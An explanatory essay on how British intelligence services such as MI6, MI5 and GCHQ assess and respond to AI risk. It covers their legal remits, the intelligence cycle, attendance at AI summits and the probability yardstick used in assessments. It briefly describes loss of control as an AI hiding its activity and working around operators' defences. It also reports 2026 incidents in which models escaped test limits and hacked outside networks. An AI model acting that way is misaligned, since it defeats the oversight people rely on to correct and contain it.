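# The role of intelligence services such as MI6 in assessing and responding to AI risk

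## What intelligence services do and where AI enters their work

An intelligence service is a government body that obtains information other people want to keep secret and passes it to the ministers and officials who can use it. Britain has three. MI6 works abroad, MI5 protects national security at home, and GCHQ intercepts communications and defends computer networks. All three now work on the risks of artificial intelligence. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in his annual public speech in October 2026 that terrorists had already tried to use AI to improve their attacks. He said MI5 was also giving serious attention to the dangers of AI itself. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported that he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), based at MI5's headquarters.

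Parliament defined the work of the three services in 1989 and 1994, mostly in terms of what people and foreign states do. Some AI risks fit those definitions closely and others fit them badly.

### Three services and two ministers

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, has two functions under section 1 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. It obtains and provides information about "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", and it performs "other tasks" relating to those actions or intentions. The second function is broad enough to cover secret operations, and MI6's *About us* page says the service delivers intelligence and "effects". MI6 may perform these functions only for national security, for the country's economic well-being, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Its characteristic method is to use human sources, or agents, who have access to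 secrets and agree to pass them on. It also uses technical sources and trades information with foreign services.

Section 3 of the same Act gives GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, two functions. The first is to monitor, use or interfere with electromagnetic and other signals and the equipment that produces them, and to obtain information from them and from encrypted material. The second is to advise on cryptography and on protecting information. GCHQ may give that advice to the armed forces, to government and, where it thinks fit, to other organisations and the general public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends against cyber attack, does most of this public work. The NCSC already uses AI as a tool. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, it applied frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to government code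 and found hundreds of possible weaknesses, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the centre's November 2026 report by the trade association techUK.

Under the Security Service Act 1989, the main function of MI5, formally the Security Service, is to protect national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of foreign powers' agents, and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. MI5 also protects the economy against threats from people overseas and supports the police against serious crime. It investigates and advises, but its staff have no executive powers, so the police make any arrests.

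Both Acts place the services under "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one. In practice the Home Secretary answers to Parliament for MI5, and the Foreign Secretary answers for MI6 and GCHQ. The Cabinet Office's 2006 handbook, *National Intelligence Machinery*, gives the fullest public account of this arrangement, though its names and budgets are out of date. The UK government's *First ever female MI6 chief appointed*, which announced in June 2025 that Blaise Metreweli would become Chief, confirms the arrangement for MI6. The heads of MI6 and GCHQ also report to the Prime Minister every year and may go to him or her at any time. Because responsibility for the services is split between two ministers, a single AI case can easily involve both. If a foreign state recruits an employee of a British AI company, for example, MI5 deals with the employee and MI6 with the recruiters.

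### From a question to a decision

Professionals describe intelligence work as a cycle. The Ministry of Defence's military doctrine, *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, divides it into direction, collection, processing and dissemination, and the same order fits the civilian services well enough. Suppose ministers want to know whether a foreign state is preparing to use AI to attack the software that runs Britain's electricity grid.

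Direction comes first, because the services do not set their own priorities. The Independent Surveillance Review, an inquiry that reported in 2015, found that the National Security Council, the main committee of ministers on security, set priorities for MI6 and GCHQ by region and theme, with a three-year outlook and an annual review. Government departments stated what they needed to know, and the priorities took the form of detailed questions tied to policy aims. An unforeseen crisis could justify a temporary requirement mid-year. Under this process, the question about the grid might begin with officials who work on energy and reach the services as several narrower questions about who runs the foreign programme, which AI models it uses, and whether anyone has ordered an attack.

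Each service then collects what it can. MI6 might look for an engineer in the foreign programme who is willing to talk. If the operation would otherwise expose MI6 officers to liability under British law, a Secretary of State can authorise it, but only if satisfied that the acts are necessary for the service's functions and their likely consequences are reasonable. GCHQ might intercept messages between the programme's managers. MI5 might learn that someone has approached an employee of a British grid company.

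This material does not yet answer the question. The engineer may be exaggerating, and the intercepted managers may be boasting to their superiors. Officers therefore judge how reliable each source is and how credible each piece of information is before they pass it on. MI6 and GCHQ mostly circulate reports from single sources, while MI5 mainly produces intelligence that it has already assessed. For a question of this size, the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), a body of analysts at the centre of government, usually brings the evidence together. Its all-source assessments combine secret reports, intercepted communications, technical data and public information. On its website, the JIO compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. In this case, public information could matter as much as secret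 intelligence, since published research on what AI models can do to industrial software would bear directly on the answer.

The draft goes to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where senior officials from across government review and endorse it. The head of the JIO chairs the committee. In 2006 its members included the heads of all three services and officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Treasury. The endorsed assessment then goes to the Prime Minister, other ministers and senior policy officials, who decide what to do. They might pay for new protective equipment, warn the foreign government privately, or judge the danger too small to justify either. Their comments and remaining doubts help shape the next round of questions. So does the JIC, whose published list of roles includes helping to write the priorities for collection.

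Its papers stop short of recommending a policy because a policy preference can distort how an official reads the evidence. An official who already favours sanctions has a motive to read thin evidence as proof of hostile intent, while one who dreads a quarrel has a motive to dismiss it. If either one writes the assessment, ministers receive an argument that looks like a finding. The Cabinet Office's handbook warns that readers with sparse or doubtful information are more likely to be misled, and lists among the dangers judgements that conform to what others expect. Britain learned this from the Iraq war. In 2004 Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and as part of its response the government created a professional head for intelligence analysts, who now sets common standards for their work.

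Assessment is only partly separate from policy. Policy departments have seats on the JIC, and members must alert their ministers to assessments that seem to call for action. The JIO also wants its papers to answer the question "so what?", which is close to asking what the government should do. The rule does more to protect the written judgement from policy than to keep assessors and policymakers apart. It matters for AI because so much depends on judgements about capabilities that few ministers can check for themselves, and because a grave assessment could support regulation, export controls or a larger budget for the services. MI5's new centre, AITAC, follows the same division, with the centre making assessments and the government deciding on the response, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a report by Politico Europe.

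In the United States, the nearest equivalents are the Central Intelligence Agency for MI6, the National Security Agency (NSA) for GCHQ and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for MI5, although the FBI is also a police force with powers of arrest. The closest match to the JIC is the National Intelligence Council, which the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* describes as about 18 senior analysts and policy experts who give the American services' best judgements on major questions. The NCSC has two counterparts, the NSA's cyber directorate and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In June, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a joint statement signed by officials from both and by the NCSC's chief executive.

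### Threats and hazards

A threat is a possible harm from an actor who has both the intent and the capability to cause it. A hazard is a possible harm that needs no hostile intent, such as an accident or a disease.

A terrorist who seeks a biological weapon is a threat, or will become one if they get it. McCallum said after his speech that many terrorists since al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 had very much wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get. They had the intent but lacked the capability, and an intelligence service can work on both. An agent inside a terrorist group may report what it plans, an intercepted order may show what it is trying to buy, and the police can arrest its members before they have anything to use.

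A natural pandemic could kill far more people, but nobody plans it, so there is no conspirator to recruit and no message to intercept. Doctors and laboratories hold the evidence, and the response consists of vaccines, hospital beds and public health measures. Intelligence services can still help in limited ways. The disease itself is outside MI6's remit, but a foreign government's attempt to hide an outbreak, which is an action of people abroad, falls within it.

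The two also call for different kinds of estimate. Past outbreaks give epidemiologists some idea of how often new ones occur. A terrorist group that learns the police are watching one supplier will try another, so its past behaviour is a less reliable guide and fresh information about its plans is more useful.

The Acts of 1989 and 1994 focus mainly on threats from people. The dangers that Parliament listed for MI5 are all things that people do, and MI6's functions concern people's actions or intentions. Central assessment is broader, and the JIO's work includes health security and climate change. Ministers can therefore receive an assessment of a hazard that no service has the job of countering.

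### Three kinds of AI risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It is the easiest AI risk for an intelligence service to take on, because there is a person with a motive behind it. The new element is uplift, which is how much the AI system increases that person's ability to do something harmful compared with what they could do without it. Someone who already wanted to cause harm but lacked the ability can therefore become a threat. Misuse by terrorists or foreign agents in Britain falls most naturally to MI5. Cyber attacks fall to GCHQ through the NCSC, which expects that by 2028 an attacker will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. MI6 looks for people abroad who are planning such misuse.

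Competition between states creates the risk that AI gives one country dangerous power over others, or that rivalry pushes several countries to take chances they would otherwise avoid. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the American intelligence community's annual threat assessment in March 2026 named China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Finding out what a foreign government is building, and what it intends to do with it, is classic work for MI6 and GCHQ. MI5 handles defence, which includes stopping spies from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever copies them to run it. The word "threat" fits this kind of risk less well, because a government may build a powerful model for its economy with no hostile plan, and form one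 later when it sees what the model can do.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. McCallum similarly distinguished misuse by human adversaries from the potential risks of AI itself, which he said people in the field call the alignment problem. He added that human history offers no experience of facing an actor smarter than ourselves. Loss of control is a hazard by the definitions above, since nobody need intend the harm. It is an unusual hazard, though, because a system that hides what it is doing and works around its operators' defences would behave more like an adversary than a disease, whether or not "intent" is the right word for what drives it.

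No service is clearly responsible for dangers from AI systems themselves. MI6 can collect intelligence on the people and companies abroad who build such systems, but an AI system is not itself a "person" in any ordinary legal sense. MI5's Act leaves more room because the words "in particular" show that its list of threats is not exhaustive. A danger to national security with no spy or terrorist behind it could therefore still come within the service's main function. GCHQ's functions may fit best on a plain reading, since they cover signals and equipment regardless of who or what is operating them, and its staff have the technical skill. This interpretation is based on the wording of the statutes, and no minister or court appears to have settled the point in public.

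Much of the relevant evidence comes from outside the services. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests frontier AI models. It is a civilian organisation that runs no agents and intercepts no communications. Its staff test, for example, whether a model would give a novice real help with a dangerous task. In a case of misuse, MI5 may learn that a group wants a weapon, and AISI can measure whether a model would help the group obtain it. McCallum said that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were all working closely with the institute, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). Testing matters more for loss of control, because the first signs may well appear in a model's behaviour, with no human plot for a spy to discover.

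## Why an intelligence chief attends an AI safety meeting

In November 2023 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in secret during the Second World War. The British government brought together ministers, AI companies, academics and campaigners to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Keast-Butler mingled openly with the heads of technology companies and with foreign officials, including some from China, and then gave the BBC her first interview since becoming director that May.

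She had two main concerns. One was that AI would make existing problems worse, since people were already using it to generate images of child abuse and to make cyber attacks easier. The other was uncertainty about what AI would do. She said some people thought it would end the world and others thought it was the best opportunity ever, and "the truth is none of us really know". GCHQ's own insight and technology did not resolve this uncertainty. Her advice was to "plan for the worst", which in practice meant guardrails and testing before companies released their products. She also called herself an AI optimist.

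Keast-Butler said the uncertainty made international collaboration vital, but she did not explain her attendance more directly. A chief might have several other reasons to attend, some of which would justify sending an engineer instead.

### Who is known to have attended

No known source places a serving or former chief of MI6 at Bletchley, at a later international AI summit, or at either of King Charles's two 2026 meetings on AI. Bletchley did have at least one other guest from the intelligence world. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC who had become a professor at Oxford, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

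The King's first meeting took place on 17 September at Dumfries House, a mansion in Ayrshire where his charity has its headquarters. The guests included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, according to The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'*. Anthropic sent Tino Cuéllar, its head of global affairs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Pope, also took part. Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, also lists the chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance.

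On 4 December the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles for AI that grew out of the first meeting. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* gave the fullest account of the guests. Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Ollie Ilott, the head of his AI Taskforce, attended. Hassabis and Sir Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, both spoke. None of these reports mentions an intelligence chief.

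Public accounts of who attended are far from complete. Before the September meeting, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) cited a Politico report that about 30 people would attend. Reporters have since identified seven. Nobody had released a final list by the day before the meeting, according to Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026). Buckingham Palace confirmed that China had sent someone but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

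The organiser was the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs private discussions on international affairs. Under its own confidentiality rule, participants may use the substance of what they hear but may never reveal who said it. The programme for its three-day conference, *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), sets out this rule and names no speakers. It is unclear whether the same rule applied at Dumfries House. MI6 may have quietly attended either royal meeting, but nothing suggests that it did.

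Former intelligence chiefs also talk about AI in other settings. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, spoke at a London event on AI and the future of espionage, according to Atlantik-Brücke's *It's the job of the state to secure society*. That event was about how spying will change rather than whether AI is safe.

### Learning what the companies know

The company that builds a frontier model holds much of the knowledge about it. Sir Richard Moore, then Chief of MI6, made a general version of this point in a 2021 speech reported by TRT World. He said adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology because mastery would give them leverage. MI6 could not hope to replicate the global technology industry, he said, "so we must tap into it".

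In Metreweli (2025), *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, his successor described a bigger shift: control over advanced technologies is moving "from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals", and some algorithms are becoming as powerful as states. Moore had mostly talked about companies as a source of tools. Metreweli described them as also holding power of their own, which gives a foreign intelligence service reason to understand what they want and what they might do. Asking them is much less risky than spying on them, because many of the leading laboratories are American and Britain would face serious consequences if it were caught spying on its closest ally's firms.

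None of this obviously requires the chief. An engineer who can spend a week reading test results and asking follow-up questions will learn more about a model than a director can over lunch. The companies don't always send technical experts either. OpenAI sent its finance chief to Dumfries House, and Anthropic sent its head of global affairs. Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader, to the December reception, according to The National. Hassabis is a scientist, but he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August.

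An intelligence chief might obtain access to AI models for British testers, who depend on companies' willingness to share them. Reporter.gr reported that, in the week of the Dumfries House meeting, AISI told members of Parliament that Anthropic had not given it a model called Mythos 5.1 to test before release. A senior official who knows a company's leaders may be able to get them to reconsider such a refusal. Still, a minister can make the same request, and Narayan was at the meeting. The case for a chief attending is strongest when the company wants something only the intelligence services can offer, such as a warning that a foreign state is trying to steal from it.

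### Meeting allies and rivals in one place

A summit lets an intelligence chief meet many people without travelling to each of them. At Bletchley, Keast-Butler could speak to company heads, allied officials and Chinese officials within two days. Rank matters more in these conversations than it does for technical questions, because heads of services deal with each other, and even an able engineer cannot commit an agency to share intelligence or promise its help.

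The argument is weak for allies, because they have other places to meet. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, their security chiefs gathered in Silicon Valley and planned to meet business leaders, according to Newsio's *Spooks come out of shadows to issue AI warning at Silicon Valley summit* (2023). Mike Burgess, the Australian intelligence chief, called the gathering "an unprecedented response to an unprecedented threat". It gave allied services a chance to meet companies without the campaigners or the Chinese delegation.

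Contact with rivals is harder to arrange, and a broader meeting could help. Metreweli said MI6 would continue to engage directly with states that work against Britain, and would use its "convening power" to bring parties together and defuse tensions, away from the glare of the media. A summit full of journalists is a poor place for such private talks, though a first meeting there might make later ones easier. But a Chinese scientist who came to discuss testing standards may say less, or may not come, if the British delegation includes the head of a spy agency. Whether that happened at Bletchley is unknown. Any government that wants technical cooperation with China should weigh this risk before giving its intelligence chief a seat.

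### Showing that the state takes the risk seriously

When the head of GCHQ spends two days at a meeting on AI safety, she shows ministers, companies and the public that a serious institution thinks the subject worth her time. An unknown engineer's attendance would not have that effect. The head of MI6 is the service's only publicly named member, according to Fortune's *Britain appoints first female MI6 head Blaise Metreweli* (2025), so an MI6 technical officer could attend only without being identified as one. Metreweli is better placed than most chiefs to act as both public representative and technical expert. She studied AI as well as anthropology, and before her promotion she was "Q", the director in charge of MI6's technology.

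A chief's presence shows that the service thinks a danger is worth attention, but the service may still think it unlikely. Keast-Butler said that she did not know how things would turn out, and her advice to plan for the worst was about how to act without knowing. Someone who saw only the guest list might have wrongly concluded that GCHQ had secret proof of catastrophe.

Governments can also send the message in other ways. Officials can brief the Cabinet in private, as they did in October 2026, and a chief can give a speech that includes both the warning and its caveats. The known British representatives at the two royal meetings were a prime minister, an AI minister and a civil servant, and nobody seems to have doubted that the government was taking AI seriously. A spy chief's attendance adds most when ministers are hard to convince, or when companies suspect the government's concern is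 insincere.

### Finding recruits and suppliers

Moore said in 2021 that MI6 "must become more open, to stay secret". His reasoning was that a service that builds its own equipment in isolation will fall behind commercial technology, and its secrets will then be easier to steal. Metreweli wants data scientists, engineers and technologists alongside traditional case officers, and said her officers would become as fluent in Python, a programming language, as in foreign languages. She also named two bodies that connect the services to outside technology. HMGCC engineers equipment for national security, and NSSIF is a government fund that invests in firms with useful products.

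These needs are real, but a safety summit is a poor place to meet them, which makes them the weakest reason to send a chief. Few of the executives there want a civil service salary, and a public speech reaches far more potential applicants. Specialists can also judge a supplier's product better than the head of the service can.

MI6 or GCHQ also has a conflict of interest if it hopes to buy a company's model or hire its best people. Its chief then has a motive to stay on good terms with the company, but may later have to tell ministers that the company's security is bad or that its product helps terrorists. A separate procurement team would not remove the conflict, but it would keep the chief out of commercial talks.

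### When a chief is asked to take sides

Safety meetings are partly arguments about policy, and a serving chief has to be careful in them because British intelligence assessments are supposed to stop short of recommending policy. Days before the Dumfries House meeting, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued that the industry might need to slow its work, with companies and countries coordinating the slowdown. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that Huang disagreed and told the guests that each company should test its own products and hold back any that were not safe enough. A chief at the meeting could safely have described how attackers were using AI. But if someone had asked whether development should slow down, any answer would have helped one side, and refusing to answer might also have been taken as a position.

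Serving chiefs have handled this differently. Metreweli said the defining challenge of the century was who guides powerful technologies "with the greatest wisdom", which doesn't commit her to any particular law. Keast-Butler went further at Bletchley and called for guardrails and testing before release. She had better grounds to do so, since testing software before release is close to what the NCSC already advises the public.

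Moore became more direct after his term as MI6 chief ended on 30 September 2025, a date recorded in the UK government's *Appointment of Sir Richard Moore*. In 2026 he told Risk Live, a risk-management conference, that governments and businesses needed time to deal with models that could act as extremely capable hackers. *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown* quotes him as wanting to find a way of "slowing things down just enough". He named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as an example of such a model and expected OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories to be in the same position.

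Retirement may explain some of the change, since a former chief can recommend a policy without committing the service to it. The technology had also advanced a great deal since 2021. His mention of the Chinese laboratories complicates his proposal. If Chinese models will soon be equally dangerous, a slowdown in London and San Francisco gains little time unless China agrees to one and others can verify its compliance. A retired chief can say this in public and people will listen, but he no longer sees the intelligence that would show whether such an agreement was realistic.

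### Whether security crowds out safety, rights and fairness

Many people who work on AI's social effects do not want spy chiefs at these meetings, because governments have limited money and attention. Many of AI's harms involve no adversary for a security service to pursue, as when a council uses a biased program to decide who receives a benefit. Once the head of an intelligence agency has described a possible bioweapon, the biased program seems minor, and officials who want funding start to describe their work as security.

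The objection is also that chiefs may rely on secret evidence that other guests cannot examine or dispute, which puts those guests at a disadvantage in an argument about priorities, and that the chiefs' agencies use AI themselves. GCHQ told the BBC in 2023 that it was trying to use AI to analyse the emotion and meaning of the communications it collects. A civil liberties group might well want a safety summit to discuss that, but the head of GCHQ is unlikely to put it on the agenda.

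The Bletchley summit only partly supports this. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. Even with GCHQ's director attending, they also discussed threats to democracy, human rights and equality, and many said governments should tackle present harms alongside future ones. However, a summary the host government wrote for publication was likely to sound inclusive, and it gives little idea of how much time each subject received.

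The King's meetings also suggest that heads of state can use the language of security without prompting from spies, and that a concern for fairness can persist alongside it. No intelligence chief is known to have attended the September meeting, yet he opened it with a warning about AI "falling into the wrong hands", which is how a security official would describe the problem. One of the ten principles that followed in December nevertheless calls for people to share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. Supporters give up little by endorsing the principles, though. PTI's *Britain's King Charles celebrates new set of 'Humane Principles for AI'* reported that the Ditchley Foundation did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation.

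Renaming AISI is a harder test because it affected what an institution with staff and a budget would study. At Bletchley, the government announced an institute that would explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

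The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Kyle said its work would not change and that the new focus would protect the public from people who wanted to turn AI against them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the security institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. That may fairly describe how its staff had spent their time, but it is hard to reconcile with the remit announced in 2023, which explicitly included bias. The critics were right that the government had dropped a subject it had promised to study.

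It is much less clear that intelligence chiefs caused this. A minister announced the change fifteen months after Bletchley, under a different governing party from the one that had founded the institute, and no public evidence shows that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ asked for it. The institute also went on studying loss of control, so safety kept its place in the institute's work while fairness did not. The objection usually misses this difference because it treats safety, rights and fairness as a single cause that security pushes aside. People who worry mainly about catastrophic accidents may therefore find the services useful allies, while people who worry mainly about discrimination have good reason to keep looking for allies elsewhere.

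Martin's account of Bletchley suggests that people from the security world do not all think alike. He saw three camps there. The "doomers" feared that people were building something cleverer than themselves and might not survive it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made their case most forcefully before the summit. The optimists, notably Meta, thought the dangers were relatively mild. Martin placed himself with the "securo-pragmatists", who sit between the other two camps but lean towards the optimists. They regard AI as a set of useful technologies that bring separate, manageable problems, among which Martin listed biased public services, disinformation, cyber attacks and bioweapons.

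A former head of the NCSC thus used the history of his own field to argue for more attention to present harms. One or two decades earlier, he wrote, governments had sincerely but wrongly feared a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They focused on a catastrophe that hardly materialised, while ordinary software flaws let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. He concluded that "hype hurts security". At the same summit, Keast-Butler wanted to plan for the worst. The two views conflict only if planning for the worst takes staff away from other work.

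Events since 2023 have weakened one part of Martin's case. He called the existential threat "probably remote" and said it looked implausible to many people. By September 2026, AI companies had reported that their models had escaped the limits of tests and hacked into outside networks, according to The Korea Times. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they make loss of control harder to dismiss as a distraction. Martin's argument about how to divide limited effort still stands, and an intelligence chief has no special authority on that question. She can tell a summit how likely an attack is and how bad it might be, but ministers must decide whether preventing it matters more than fixing a biased benefits system, because they have to answer to the people affected by both.

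## How a threat assessment of AI is made

In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" is defined as a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. Analysts judge how likely an attack is by asking who would want to carry it out, whether they could, and how far the evidence can be trusted. They use the same method for AI as for bombs or spies, although AI changes faster and much of the evidence about it comes from companies that sell AI products.

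### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts add a third factor, opportunity, to the intent and capability that make someone a threat. Opportunity means a target that is open to attack. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains how the government scores the dangers in its National Risk Register, uses nearly the same list. For terrorist and cyber attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets, then combine the three into one percentage. Ministers can then compare a deliberate attack with a flood or an epidemic on the same chart.

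AI can change intent, capability and opportunity. Rediff reported McCallum's warning that AI can produce radicalising material tailored to one person, which could give more people the intent. Uplift increases capability. Opportunity depends on defences, and Britain's have gaps. Security tests in the summer of 2026 found 407 weaknesses in nine government bodies, according to Okaz (2026), a Saudi newspaper relaying a report in The Times. One weakness would have let an attacker alter the code behind a major digital service.

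The owners of a system can also use AI to find and fix its weaknesses before attackers exploit them, so attackers may have fewer opportunities even as they become more capable. An assessment therefore needs more than proof that a model can do something dangerous.

### Weighing the sources

Officers grade a source separately from its information because the accuracy of a report doesn't always match the reliability of the person who supplied it. NATO's standard system gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and the information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. An improbable rumour from a usually reliable agent would be graded B5.

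The *Common Analytical Standards* (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment [PHIA], 2025) also tell analysts to consider how complete and how old their information is, and whether somebody meant to deceive them. Analysts should say which sources matter most to a judgement and where important information is missing. They must separate information from assumption. For example, an analyst who assumes that a terrorist group can buy a poison, without knowing whether it can, should tell the reader.

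The age of evidence matters a great deal with AI, since a test of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. The origin of a claim matters too, because ten news stories may all repeat one company's announcement. An AI company can gain by making its model sound powerful to investors and harmless to regulators, so analysts have to check whether its claims exaggerate the model's abilities or its safety. AISI's own tests help them do this.

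### The probability yardstick

Words like "may" and "serious risk" let a writer sound informed without committing to a specific judgement. The probability yardstick prevents this by assigning a probability range to each of seven terms. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
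| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to exact figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as "55 per cent" would look more precise than the judgement behind it. There are gaps between the ranges assigned to the terms, so an analyst who puts the chance at 22 per cent has to pick the nearest term. There is no term for an even chance. In an assessment, "realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not. It is the easiest term to misread because in ordinary English it could describe almost anything that might happen.

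The scale only works if readers know it. In experiments, people often understand probability terms differently from the official definitions, even with the table in front of them. Allies also use other scales. NATO's 2016 version applied "likely" to anything from 60 to 90 per cent, which covers most of the range of two British terms.

PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* requires members of the government's intelligence analysis profession to use the yardstick, whatever their department. Officials and ministers do not have to use it in speeches. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told an audience in November 2026 that Britain faced "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). That phrase is not on the scale and could mean 10 per cent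 or 60. CNA reported that Burnham told MPs in October that Iran was "highly likely" to have coordinated a recent scare at an airbase. This is harder to interpret because "highly likely" is on the scale, so the prime minister may have meant an analyst's 80 to 90 per cent or may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense.

### Why confidence is separate

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how well founded the estimate of that probability is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give a secretive laboratory about a 50 per cent chance of finishing a new model this year, but with low confidence, because one new report from an agent could move the estimate to 10 or 90 per cent.

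British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They base this on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. PHIA also asks for a short statement of what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would reduce the uncertainty.

Changeability is a problem for assessments of AI, because a judgement based on excellent evidence may still go out of date within months. According to El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site relaying Politico, McCallum said that MI5's specialists who study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years were finding that AI had shortened those timescales.

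The confidence rating should affect what ministers do. If analysts call an attack unlikely with high confidence, a minister can plan around odds of about three in ten. If they call it unlikely with low confidence, it may be better to pay for more testing first, or to prepare anyway in case the true odds are much higher.

### What one published judgement commits the NCSC to

In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment that draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. One of its judgements is that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is "unlikely to 2027".

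By the yardstick, the NCSC was telling the operators of power stations and hospitals that such attacks had between a one-in-four and a one-in-three chance of arriving within about two years. That risk is too high for them to ignore, even if the assessment sounds reassuring.

In the next sentence, the NCSC states without qualification that skilled attackers will need to stay involved. This is hard to reconcile with a 25 to 35 per cent chance of full automation, because it implies the same chance that they will not. A reader who remembered only the unqualified statement would be more certain than the NCSC was.

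The judgement covers only full automation. The NCSC thought skilled attackers would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, so a mostly automated attack would fit its expectations. A single fully automated attack would not prove the NCSC wrong either, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. To test how accurate its analysts are, someone would have to collect many of their "unlikely" judgements and count how many came true.

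Even then, some events are difficult to score. The NCSC had been assessing what hostile hackers would do, but the break-ins by AI models during company tests in 2026 were highly automated and no hostile hacker planned them. The phrase "to 2027" could also mean to the start or the end of that year.

In the same assessment, the NCSC also judged that if cyber defences lagged behind or did not change, there was a realistic possibility (40 to just under 50 per cent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It did not estimate how likely defences were to lag, so readers who want the overall risk have to estimate that themselves. Those who expect prompt improvements will reach a much lower figure than those who expect slow ones.

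The published assessment gives no confidence ratings either, although it warns that technical surprise is likely. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence supports a judgement that something is "unlikely".

A growing danger is also hard to show on the yardstick. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The 2025 assessment again used "almost certainly" for an increase in their frequency and intensity. The scale has no higher term, so the NCSC could show any increase in its concern only in how it described the harm.

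In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI mainly to improve existing methods of attack and to create few new ones. This part of the assessment has held up so far. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (November 2026) reported that none of the AI use the NCSC had seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. This is good evidence but incomplete, because the NCSC does not see every attack.

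Press reports of the NCSC's November 2026 forecast about AI-powered ransomware show how easily such probability terms get changed. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* quotes the NCSC as calling an attack "highly likely", which means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent, but its headline uses "likely", which means 55 to 75 per cent. The techUK summary of the annual review also uses "likely".

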